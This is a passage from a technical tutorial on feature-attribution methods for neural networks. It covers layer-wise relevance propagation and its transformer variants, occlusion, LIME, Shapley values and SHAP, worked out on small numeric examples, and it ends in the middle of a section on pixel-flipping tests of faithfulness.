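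R_i = Σ_j ( d_ij / Σ_i d_ij ) · R_j

Here d_ij is w_ij · (x_i − l_i) if the weight is positive and w_ij · (x_i − h_i) if it is negative. In both cases, d_ij is the pixel's distance from the value least favorable to neuron j, multiplied by the size of the weight. A black pixel can therefore get a high score from a neuron that responds to darkness.

The w²-rule, derived for inputs that can take any real value, divides R_j in proportion to the squared weights w_ij². Within this layer, the division does not depend on the input's value.

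The rules give quite different results even for the two-input network:

| Rule | Scores at (3, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rule in both layers | (3, 0) | 3 |
| ε-rule in both layers, ε = 1 | (1.65, 0.05) | 1.7 |
| γ-rule in both layers, γ = 1 | (2.7, 0.3) | 3 |
| α = 1, β = 0 in both layers | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 |
| z^B-rule at the input, range 0 to 4 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| w²-rule at the input | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 |

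Montavon and colleagues compared the input rules on real data by training a small network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Sensitivity analysis placed considerable relevance at the border of the image, which contains no information. The w²-rule gave blurred heatmaps that did not quite line up with the digit. The z^B-rule also gave blurred heatmaps, but they covered the whole digit and lined up with it. The researchers judged the alignment by eye, so the comparison mainly shows that the heatmaps look plausible.

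### Which rule to try first

In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend starting with α = 1, β = 0 in the hidden layers and, in the input layer, the rule that suits the data. These rules are stable, are derived from theory and have no parameters to tune. If the heatmap is too diffuse or needs to show evidence against the decision, they suggest α = 2, β = 1 in the hidden layers. That setting worked well on CaffeNet, an early image network, but α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. If neither setting is satisfactory, they suggest trying a larger set of rules and choosing among them by pixel-flipping, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and records how quickly the output falls. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) state in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that no single rule works equally well for all models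 and data sets.

Researchers now often use different rules in different layers. Samek and colleagues, in their later review, describe the γ-rule as particularly suitable for the lower convolutional layers and the ε-rule or plain rule as suitable for others. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule in the classification layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers of networks that classify microscope images of tissue. The tutorial's default, α = 1, β = 0 throughout, is a good first try for a network that detects one thing. For a classifier with many classes, a mixture with the ε-rule near the output seems safer, because the default can blur the differences between classes.

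The network's structure also affects the explanation. The tutorial recommends using few fully connected layers, since LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons there. It also recommends sum or average pooling over max-pooling, and biases that are zero or negative. Someone explaining a finished model cannot change these features, but can treat departures from the recommendations as a reason for caution. If the network has max-pooling layers, dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations in the pool keeps the explanation continuous, while giving it all to the largest activation, as Bach and colleagues did, does not.

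LRP's main practical advantage is speed. In a benchmark by Samek and colleagues, it produced 204 explanations per second for VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for a smoothed version of integrated gradients with 25 evaluations and 2.4 for covering the image patch by patch. This speed makes LRP convenient for explaining a whole data set. Users can also restrict the backward pass to the relevance that flows through a chosen neuron or feature map, which separates parts of an explanation that would overlap in an ordinary heatmap.

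### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by heuristics. Deep Taylor decomposition derives the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 by applying a Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time. A suitable root point (an input where the output is zero) can be hard to find for a whole network but is much easier to find for a single ReLU neuron.

The derivation needs two assumptions. The first is that the biases are not positive, b_k ≤ 0. The second is that the relevance of each neuron has the form R_k = a_k c_k, where c_k is positive and approximately constant. At the output, R = f(x), so the factor is exactly 1. The relevance of neuron k can then be written as a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights:

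R_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk c_k + b_k c_k)

To find a root point, we reduce all the excitatory inputs by the same fraction t and leave the inhibitory inputs alone. As t goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's excitatory input shrinks to nothing. Since the bias is not positive, the relevance must reach zero somewhere on the way. At that point the excitatory inputs have changed by t·a_j and the others by nothing, so the first-order Taylor terms are

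R_{j←k} = t · a_j w_jk⁺ c_k.

The function is linear between the root point and the actual activations, so there are no higher-order terms and the shares must add up to R_k. This fixes t = R_k / (c_k Σ_j a_j w_jk⁺). Substituting it gives

R_{j←k} = (a_j w_jk⁺ / Σ_j a_j w_jk⁺) · R_k,

which is the rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

To repeat the step one layer down, the relevance there must have the same form. Adding up the shares gives R_j = a_j c_j with

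c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ · (a_k / Σ_j a_j w_jk⁺) · c_k.

This factor is positive but not strictly constant, because a_j also appears inside the sums. Montavon and colleagues argue that the dependence is weak, since two nested sums dilute the effect of a single activation. This is reasonable only for a wide layer. In the two-input network, each hidden neuron's relevance is exactly half its activation, so the factor is constant for the step from the hidden layer to the inputs. If there were another layer below, the assumption of a constant factor would fail, because the factor for x1 is 5/6 at (3, 1) and 1/2 at (3, 3).

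Many trained networks also violate the assumption about biases. When Montavon and colleagues explained CaffeNet and GoogleNet without retraining them, they treated each positive bias as an additional neuron that could receive relevance. The heatmaps covered whole objects, including both frogs in one picture, but some of the relevance went to the biases instead of the pixels.

### Two objections to the theory

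Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, argued that this rule and several similar ones largely ignore the later layers of a network, the ones closest to its output, because relevance is averaged repeatedly on the way down. With α = 1 and β = 0, each neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons below it in non-negative fractions that add up to one. Suppose that each of two neurons in every layer passes 60 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40 percent to the other. If all the relevance starts at the left neuron, the distribution is (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. If it starts at the right neuron, the distribution after three layers is almost the same, (0.496, 0.504). The heatmap therefore hardly depends on where the relevance started, and so on which class is being explained.

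This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know why a model chose one class over another. It affects some forms of LRP more than others. The plain rule and the ε-rule allow negative shares, so differences between starting points need not shrink. This is a good reason to use these rules in the upper layers, although they produce noisier scores.

A related difficulty is that the raw score for one class often responds to other classes. When Samek and colleagues explained the raw score for "passenger car" on a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive, both vehicles contributed positively. They then explained the log-odds of the class, rewritten as a small additional network that compares "passenger car" with its competitors, and the locomotive's contribution became negative. This contrast is useful only if the layers below preserve it. If they average everything, positive and negative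 relevance will end up on the same pixels and cancel.

The other objection concerns the root points. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argued in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the method reduces to gradient times input if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly. If the root points may depend on the input, the theory can justify practically any explanation.

The hidden neuron max(0, x1 − x2) shows how much the scores can depend on the choice of root. At (3, 1) its output is 2, and every point with x1 = x2 is a root. The root (1, 1) assigns the whole 2 to x1, (3, 3) assigns it all to x2, and (2, 2) assigns 1 to each. The first division attributes the neuron's activity to x1 being high, and the second to x2 being low. All three roots are valid inputs, and all three divisions conserve relevance and contain no negative scores. The resulting scores for the whole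 network are (2.5, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 1), respectively.

Montavon and colleagues say the root point should be a possible input close to the actual one, so that it removes the evidence for the class and changes little else. But the closest root here is (2, 2), and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 uses (1, 1), which is only the closest root on a line chosen to make the calculation easy. The derivation therefore shows that the rule is one consistent way of dividing the output, but doesn't rule out the alternatives. Empirical evidence is a better defense of the rule. The tutorial recommends comparing rules by a quality test when the default is unsatisfactory, and the choice then depends more on the test than on the theory.

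### Why transformers need new rules

The rules so far assume that a neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image models, also multiply activations by each other. In attention, their central operation, the network computes a query, key and value vector for each token. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, converts the results into attention weights, and uses these to compute a weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors.

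Three parts of this computation cause trouble:

- **Products.** An attention weight of 0.5 times a value of 4 gives 2. If we treat the weight as fixed, the value gets all the relevance, and if we treat the value as fixed, the weight does. Doing both counts the 2 twice.
- **Softmax.** This function converts the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each weight depends on all the scores, and two scores of zero still give weights of 0.5 each, so zero input does not mean zero output.
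- **Normalization layers.** These subtract the mean of a token's activations and divide by their standard deviation. If all the activations double, the output stays the same. Gradient times input therefore gives scores that add up to zero, and the relevance disappears. One remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a fixed number, which makes the layer linear.

An attention weight determines only how much of a token's value vector enters one sum in one layer, so attention weights alone don't measure a token's relevance to the output. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5. The contribution can also count against the answer, even though the attention weight is always positive. After the first layer, each position already contains information from other tokens.

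*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) summarizes how researchers have handled attention when explaining models. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights do not always agree with gradient-based importance or with the model's behavior. Attention rollout (2020) combined the attention matrices of all layers to trace information through the network. Later methods combined attention weights with LRP scores, and researchers eventually developed LRP rules for the attention mechanism itself.

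### AttnLRP

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) is the best known of these rule sets. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) give its two central rules in *Always Keep Your Promises*. For a product of attention weights and values, AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each factor. In the example above, if the product has relevance 2, the attention weight and the value each get 1.

For the softmax, let x_i be the input scores, s_i the resulting weights, and R_i the relevance of those weights. The relevance of input i is then

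x_i · (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j).

This rule does not conserve relevance. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, the rule assigns 0.27 to the first score and 0 to the second. The remaining 0.73 goes to the constant term of the linear approximation behind the rule, so no input receives it. How the rule divides relevance also depends on the scores' zero point, which is arbitrary. Scores of 0 and −1 give the same weights, but the rule then assigns the 0.27 to the second score. AttnLRP's relevance scores are therefore difficult to interpret as exact shares of the output, though they can still rank the tokens well.

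Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, applied AttnLRP to language models that also process images or sound. They found that the image or sound often had low relevance when the model answered incorrectly.

### Relevance for position

A transformer has no built-in representation of word order, so it needs a signal for each token's position. Some models add a position vector to the token's embedding at the input. Many newer ones, including the LLaMA models, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish and colleagues noticed that existing LRP methods assigned no relevance to these signals. If the first layer receives the sum of an embedding and a position vector, reporting only the embedding's share leaves out part of the relevance.

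PA-LRP treats each input as a pair of a token and its position. If the model adds a position vector to the embedding at the input, PA-LRP uses the ε-rule to divide the relevance between the two. If the model rotates queries and keys instead, PA-LRP collects half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key in every layer. It then adds up the positive parts of all these scores to get one number per token. Because this discards negative relevance, the final scores no longer add up to the output, although the propagation rules were designed to conserve relevance.

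The researchers tested PA-LRP by masking tokens in order of relevance and measuring the effect on the model. The improvements over AttnLRP were mostly modest:

| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | Area under activation curve (higher is better) | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | Area under error curve (lower is better) | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
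| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | Area under error curve (lower is better) | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple-choice questions | Area under activation curve (higher is better) | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next-token prediction | Area under activation curve (higher is better) | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The paper reports a 51 percent improvement for Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure is for the position-only scores. The full method reduced the error by 39 percent. In image models, PA-LRP was better at identifying patches that could be removed without harm, by about 4 points on average, but it was worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons that removed the most relevant patches first.

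The position-only scores did about as well as AttnLRP, but they still contain information about content. The relevance of a rotation comes from the query and key it acts on, and both depend on the word. The experiment therefore cannot cleanly separate the effect of a token's identity from that of its position, and the result does not mean that the words hardly mattered.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

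Until recently, applying LRP to a new architecture took a lot of programming. Lee and Millan Arias note that AttnLRP's software supports only certain models, each of which needs a modified copy with the propagation rules built in. Their method, DynamicLRP, instead defines rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Every architecture combines the same fairly small set of operations, so the rules carry over to new models.

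LRP needs some numbers that deep learning libraries do not keep. These libraries record each operation so that they can compute gradients later. The gradient of a sum a + b is 1 with respect to each term, so the library does not store a and b, but LRP cannot divide the sum's relevance between them without their values. DynamicLRP postpones the division and leaves a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It continues backward until it reaches an operation that stored the necessary values, recomputes a and b from them, and completes the division. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in the computations of 15 models, including speech recognizers and a language model that does not use attention.

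Their suggested rule for addition divides the relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. Bach and colleagues had warned against this kind of division. If a is 3, b is −1 and the sum has relevance 2, the shares are 1.5 and 0.5, so a term that lowered the sum gets positive relevance. The plain rule, which keeps the signs, would give 3 and −1.

On image models, the researchers removed pixels or patches in order of relevance, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves. For VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, an established LRP library 1.69, and SmoothGrad 1.50. For a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while integrated gradients scored 0.10 and gradient times input did no better than chance. On the transformer, DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP, processing 9.7 images per second against 6.0, but used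 more memory. It passed relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention block and skipped the softmax, so its relevance scores reflect what the attended patches contributed, but not why the model attended to them.

For text, Lee and Millan Arias used two models that answer questions by finding a passage in a given text. The highest-scoring token lay within the model's own answer in 97.5 percent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6 percent for Flan-T5-large. This is a fairly weak test of faithfulness, because a model that selects a passage will almost inevitably depend on the words in it. A user who asks why the model selected that passage probably wants to know which words in the question and the surrounding text led to that choice.

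## Scores computed by removing or changing inputs

Another way to score a model's inputs is to remove or change some of them and record how the output changes. This only requires running the model, so it works for any kind of model. But one explanation can take thousands of runs, and something has to replace the removed inputs.

### Occlusion

The simplest such method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a gray square across photographs and recorded a network's output at each position to see whether the network was using the object or its surroundings. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the text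 on the car, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. A feature can therefore strongly activate part of a network without being the main basis for its decision.

The occlusion score of an input, or of a group of inputs such as an image patch, is

R_i = f(x) − f(x without i),

where "without i" means that a gray patch or some other baseline replaces it. Dividing a 224 × 224 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels requires 196 runs, plus one for the original. Since a gray square is itself an unusual thing to find in a photograph, Samek and colleagues mention filling the gap with content from a generative model instead. They also describe a method that searches for the small occluding pattern that lowers the output most, and similar searches over regions of a road scene can help explain driving planners.

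For the network that returns the larger of two numbers, with zero as the baseline, removing x1 from the input (3, 1) lowers the output from 3 to 1, and removing x2 leaves it at 3. The occlusion scores are therefore (2, 0), which add up to 2 instead of 3. Occlusion gives x2 a score of 0 because it removes only one input at a time. Removing x2 changes the output only if x1 has already been removed, in which case the output falls from 1 to 0.

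At (3, 3), both scores are zero because either input alone gives the same output. The same can happen when two laboratory tests point to the same disease, or when a photograph contains two dogs. Occlusion can also give too much credit. For f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 at (1, 1), removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input gets a score of 1 and the scores sum to twice the output.

### LIME

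Removing several inputs at once reveals such backups. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which approximates the model near one input by a simple linear formula:

1. Divide the input into units that a person can understand, such as words or patches of similar pixels. Describe each altered version of the input by a list z, in which 1 means that a unit is present and 0 that it is absent.
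2. Remove random sets of units to make many altered versions, and run the model on each.
3. Weight each version by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses.
4. Fit the formula g(z) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i z_i to the model's outputs by weighted least squares, allowing only a limited number of nonzero coefficients.

The coefficients φ_i are the relevance scores. The two-input network outputs 3 with both inputs present, 3 with x1 alone, 1 with x2 alone and 0 with neither. If we use each of these four versions once, measure straight-line distance between the lists and set the width σ to 1, the scores are about (2.27, 0.27). A very small width would give the occlusion scores, (2, 0), and a very large one would give (2.5, 0.5). The user has to choose the width without knowing which of these scores are right.

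With 5,000 altered versions of the input, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by 1,000 decision trees, but about 10 minutes for an image network. LIME also exposed a problem in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. One of the words with high scores was "Posting", which came from the message headers. It appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the "Atheism" class.

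Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits. The chosen units cannot represent some kinds of model behavior. For example, removing patches cannot reveal that a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone. The model may also be too nonlinear, even near the input, for any linear formula to fit. Users can check this by measuring how well the formula predicts the model's outputs for the altered versions, and it makes sense to report that figure with the scores.

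### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's hand-picked weights with a principle from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley had proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For an explanation, the M inputs are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The Shapley value of input i is

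φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all M! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore an input's average contribution over all orders in which one could add the inputs.

In the two-input network, adding x1 first gives contributions of (3, 0) and adding x2 first gives (2, 1), so the Shapley values are (2.5, 0.5). Occlusion uses only the contribution each input makes when added last.

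| Method | Scores at (3, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (2, 0) | 2 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | (2.27, 0.27) | 2.54 |
| Shapley values | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 |

People seem to find the Shapley division natural. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 participants to divide money among three men whose joint earnings depended on the highest score any of them achieved. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $5 together. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and nothing, whereas occlusion would give the best player $1 and the others nothing. The participants' divisions agreed much better with Shapley values than with the rival methods in the study. This is evidence that the scores are plausible, but not that they are faithful to a complicated model.

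### Why these scores and no others

Shapley values are the only scores that have all four of these properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output with all inputs present minus the output with none.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- **Dummy:** an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one model's output is the sum of two others', so are its scores.

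Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which we can illustrate with the two-input network. Any v can be written as a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed value when every input in a particular group is present and zero otherwise. Here the game for x1 alone has value 3, the game for x2 alone has value 1, and the game for the pair has value −1, which corrects for their overlap. Within each game, inputs outside the group get zero by the dummy property, and the members split the value equally by symmetry and completeness. By linearity, we can add each input's shares across the games, so x1 gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and x2 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

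Lundberg and Lee derive the same scores from a different set of properties, including consistency, which requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every set as before. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that an older method for decision trees violates consistency. That method credits each variable with the change in the average output when the tree splits on it.

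Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, all four combinations are equally common, and the tree splits on fever first. The average risk is 20. It rises to 40 for patients with a fever and to 80 if they also have a cough, so the older method gives fever a score of 20 and cough a score of 40. If the risk for everyone with a cough is then raised by 10 and the tree splits on cough first, cough matters more than before, but its score under the older method drops from 40 to 25. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

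These results are weaker than they may sound. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the scores are unique only if one requires all the properties. The theorem also takes v as given, so it doesn't determine what the output should be when an input is absent.

### Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation needs v for every set of inputs, and M inputs have 2^M sets. That is 1,048,576 sets for 20 variables and over a billion for 30. If each v is an average over 100 background examples, explaining one decision with 20 variables takes more than 100 million runs of the model. Lundberg and Lee call their framework SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), and its two best-known algorithms reduce this computation in different ways.

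Kernel SHAP works for any model. It is based on Lundberg and Lee's proof that LIME's regression gives exact Shapley values if it includes every set and weights a set S by

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ],

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the linear formula to match the model's output in both cases. In the two-input network, this means φ_0 = 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 = 3. The regression then looks for scores as close as possible to the outputs with one input present, 3 and 1, and finds (2.5, 0.5).

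With 10 inputs, Kernel SHAP gives a set of one or nine inputs 70 times the weight of a set of five. Very small sets show an input's effect almost on its own, and very large sets show its effect when nearly all the other inputs are present. LIME gives extra weight only to the large sets. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples some of the sets and estimates all the scores from the same model runs. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs to reach a given accuracy than estimating each Shapley value separately.

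TreeSHAP is much faster but works only for decision trees and sums of trees, such as random forests. Each path through a tree of depth D tests at most D variables, so it leaves out most of them. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each leaf, instead of trying the sets one by one. By linearity, it then adds up the scores from all the trees. For T trees with at most L leaves each, the time grows in proportion to T·L·D² instead of T·L·2^M, where M is the number of input variables. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 input variables in 0.08 seconds.

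The same paper separates interactions from the effects of single inputs. For the two-number network, x1 has a main effect of 3, x2 has a main effect of 1, and their interaction is −1. The negative interaction shows that the two inputs partly duplicate each other, which the scores (2.5, 0.5) do not show.

### Two meanings of "absent"

So far an absent input has had the value zero. SHAP usually fills in values from a sample of real data and averages the model's outputs. One can draw these values in two ways:

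- **Interventional absence** ignores the values of the inputs that are present: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The absent inputs come from the data as a whole.
- **Conditional absence** takes the present values into account: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The absent inputs come only from cases that match what is known.

The two agree if the present and absent inputs are independent. Otherwise they can differ greatly, as in this example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both have a mean of 0. We want to explain the output 1 at (1, 1).

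| Inputs present | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. If we know only that x2 is 1 and fill in x1 independently, the average output is 0. If we use the fact that x1 must then also be 1, the output is 1. The interventional scores are therefore (1, 0) and the conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5). With a weaker connection between the variables, the conditional scores fall between these two results. If the variables are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the conditional scores are (1 − ρ/2, ρ/2).

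### The case for interventional scores

Janzing and colleagues argue that x2 deserves no credit because changing x2 never changes the program's output. The program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Setting some inputs to chosen values is an intervention that breaks their connection with the remaining inputs but preserves the connections among the remaining inputs. The average output after this intervention is the interventional v(S).

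They also compared the two kinds of score on linear models, where they took the true contribution of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional scores had smaller errors. This is weak evidence because the interventional score for a linear model equals that same product, so the comparison was circular.

The loan experiment in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) is more useful because it measures something an applicant might care about. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's variables by score, and set up to 10 of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. Conditional scores give some credit to variables that the model does not use but that are correlated with ones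 it does, and changing those unused variables has no effect on the prediction.

### The case for conditional scores

Interventional scores require running the model on combinations of input values that may never occur, such as (1, −1) in the exact-copy example, or one patient's height with another's weight. The model's output for such off-distribution inputs may be arbitrary. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much this harms the explanations in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. In their artificial data, all 20 variables of a normal example were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five variables were noisy readings of the opposite value.

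A detector separated outliers from normal examples without error, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the five variables that made it an outlier. Interventional scores failed to do this in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Their calculation mixed values from different examples, which created new outliers, so it compared the real outlier with artificial ones. Conditional scores failed far less often.

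The researchers also showed that interventional scores can conceal a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then continued training with a penalty for dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people, but its interventional score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar. The zero correctly reflects that changing only the entry for sex no longer matters, but it doesn't show that the predictions are unrelated to sex, because other variables can carry the same information.

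Conditional scores can be nonzero for a variable that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it still got a nonzero score because it is correlated with the model's inputs. Such a score can reveal that a model relies on a substitute for an excluded variable, but it would mislead a programmer who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

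Kumar and colleagues find serious problems with both choices. One is that conditional scores depend on which variables the explanation includes. Suppose f = A · B, where A and B are independent with mean 0, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. Each gets a score of 1/2. If we add an exact copy of B, called C, the conditional scores become 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A now appears four times as important as B, although the model's behavior is unchanged. Interventional scores would stay at 1/2 each for A and B, with 0 for C, as long as the model ignores C.

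### Which to use for tabular data

The choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. Chen and colleagues consider interventional scores the best choice for most explanations of a model. Sarpong and Commey likewise associate interventional scores with debugging, and conditional scores with finding which variables are predictive in the observed data. They recommend that researchers state in every study which version they computed.

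Chen and colleagues give an example where conditional scores are better. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they were also high for genes that the model did not use. A researcher choosing genes for further experiments would want to see those genes, but a bank customer asking about a rejected application would not want to see inputs that the model did not use.

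Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional absence, but Kernel SHAP approximates it by assuming that the inputs are independent, so its scores are interventional. The original TreeSHAP estimates conditional averages from the number of training examples in each branch. It gives a score of zero to any variable that the trees do not use, and in one test by Frye and colleagues its scores roughly followed the interventional ones. TreeSHAP now also has an interventional mode, and the two modes give different scores when variables are correlated.

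Conditional scores are harder to compute because they require estimating how the absent variables depend on the present ones. One approach trains a separate regression model for each set of variables to predict f(x) from those variables alone, which means 254 models for eight variables. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN takes the data as part of its input and predicts without further training.

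In their comparison, TabPFN was the most accurate method in most cases and only marginally worse in the others, particularly where the explained model's output was not smooth. Methods that assume normally distributed data did better on simulated normal data but notably worse on data from another distribution. TabPFN therefore seems a good first choice for conditional scores when there are few variables. It doesn't reduce the number of sets, and Olsen and Christensen used only data small enough to go through every set.

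Two variables that are nearly copies of each other are often better scored as one group. In the example with f = x1, the pair gets a score of 1 under either kind of absence. If grouping would hide an important distinction, one can compute both conditional and interventional scores for each variable. A variable with a high conditional score and an interventional score near zero probably carries information that the model gets from another input.

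### How sampling noise shows itself

Most SHAP and LIME calculations use random samples, so running them again can give different scores for the same model and input. In the two-input network, a single random order gives either (3, 0) or (2, 1). Each score's average over n random orders has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 orders. An error of this size doesn't change the ranking when the scores are 2.5 and 0.5, but it can reverse the order of two variables that score 0.50 and 0.47.

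Noise therefore tends to appear as a change in the ranking. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), researchers ran Kernel SHAP five times on a heart-arrhythmia data set with many input variables, and no variable ranked in the top three more than three times. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that the ranking changes between runs.

Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, notes that the uncertainty from sampling sets disappears once the calculation includes every set. Sampling without replacement makes use of this by never evaluating the same set twice. But v(S) is usually an average over a sample of background examples, and a different sample can change the scores even if the calculation covers every set. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* also tested a diabetes data set with eight variables,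 allowing Kernel SHAP 256 sets, which is all of them. The leading variable could still change between runs, so the likely cause is the random choice of 100 background examples.

The simplest check is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds and background samples and report how much the scores vary. Aanes instead estimates the scores' standard deviations by bootstrapping (resampling the sets already evaluated). For users who mainly need the ranking, *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) provides tests of whether an observed order is reliable, and sampling procedures that continue until the top K variables are correct with a chosen probability. These checks apply to one trained model. A ranking that passes them may still flip when the developer retrains the model, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found for 48 percent of comparisons between two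 nearly identical tumor measurements.

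## Testing whether the scores reflect the model

Relevance scores can be stable from run to run and still misrepresent the model. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to see. A heatmap that covers a tumor is plausible because a radiologist would look there too, but the model may have relied on something else, such as a trace left by the scanner. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes two cases in which an explanation has only one of these properties. A heatmap may cover the lesion even though altering the lesion hardly affects the prediction, which makes it plausible but not faithful. Or it may correctly show that the model relies on a confounder, which makes it faithful but no help in diagnosing the patient.

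In the pointing game, a popular measure of heatmap quality, a heatmap succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Sarpong and Commey object that such measures compare the heatmap with a human annotation instead of with the model. If a classifier recognizes horses by a copyright tag outside the box, a faithful heatmap fails this test.

Visual inspection is also an unreliable way to judge whether a heatmap reflects the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, and some looked strikingly similar to it.

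Researchers normally do not know the correct scores, so they test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly. They change the input, the model or the training data and check whether the result fits the scores.

### Removing inputs in order of their scores

The oldest of these tests is pixel-flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers:

1. Record the model's output for the complete input.
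2. Find the pixel or patch with the highest relevance score among those that remain.
3. Remove it, for example by setting it to black, and record the output again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing is left.
5. Plot the recorded outputs in order and calculate the area under the curve.

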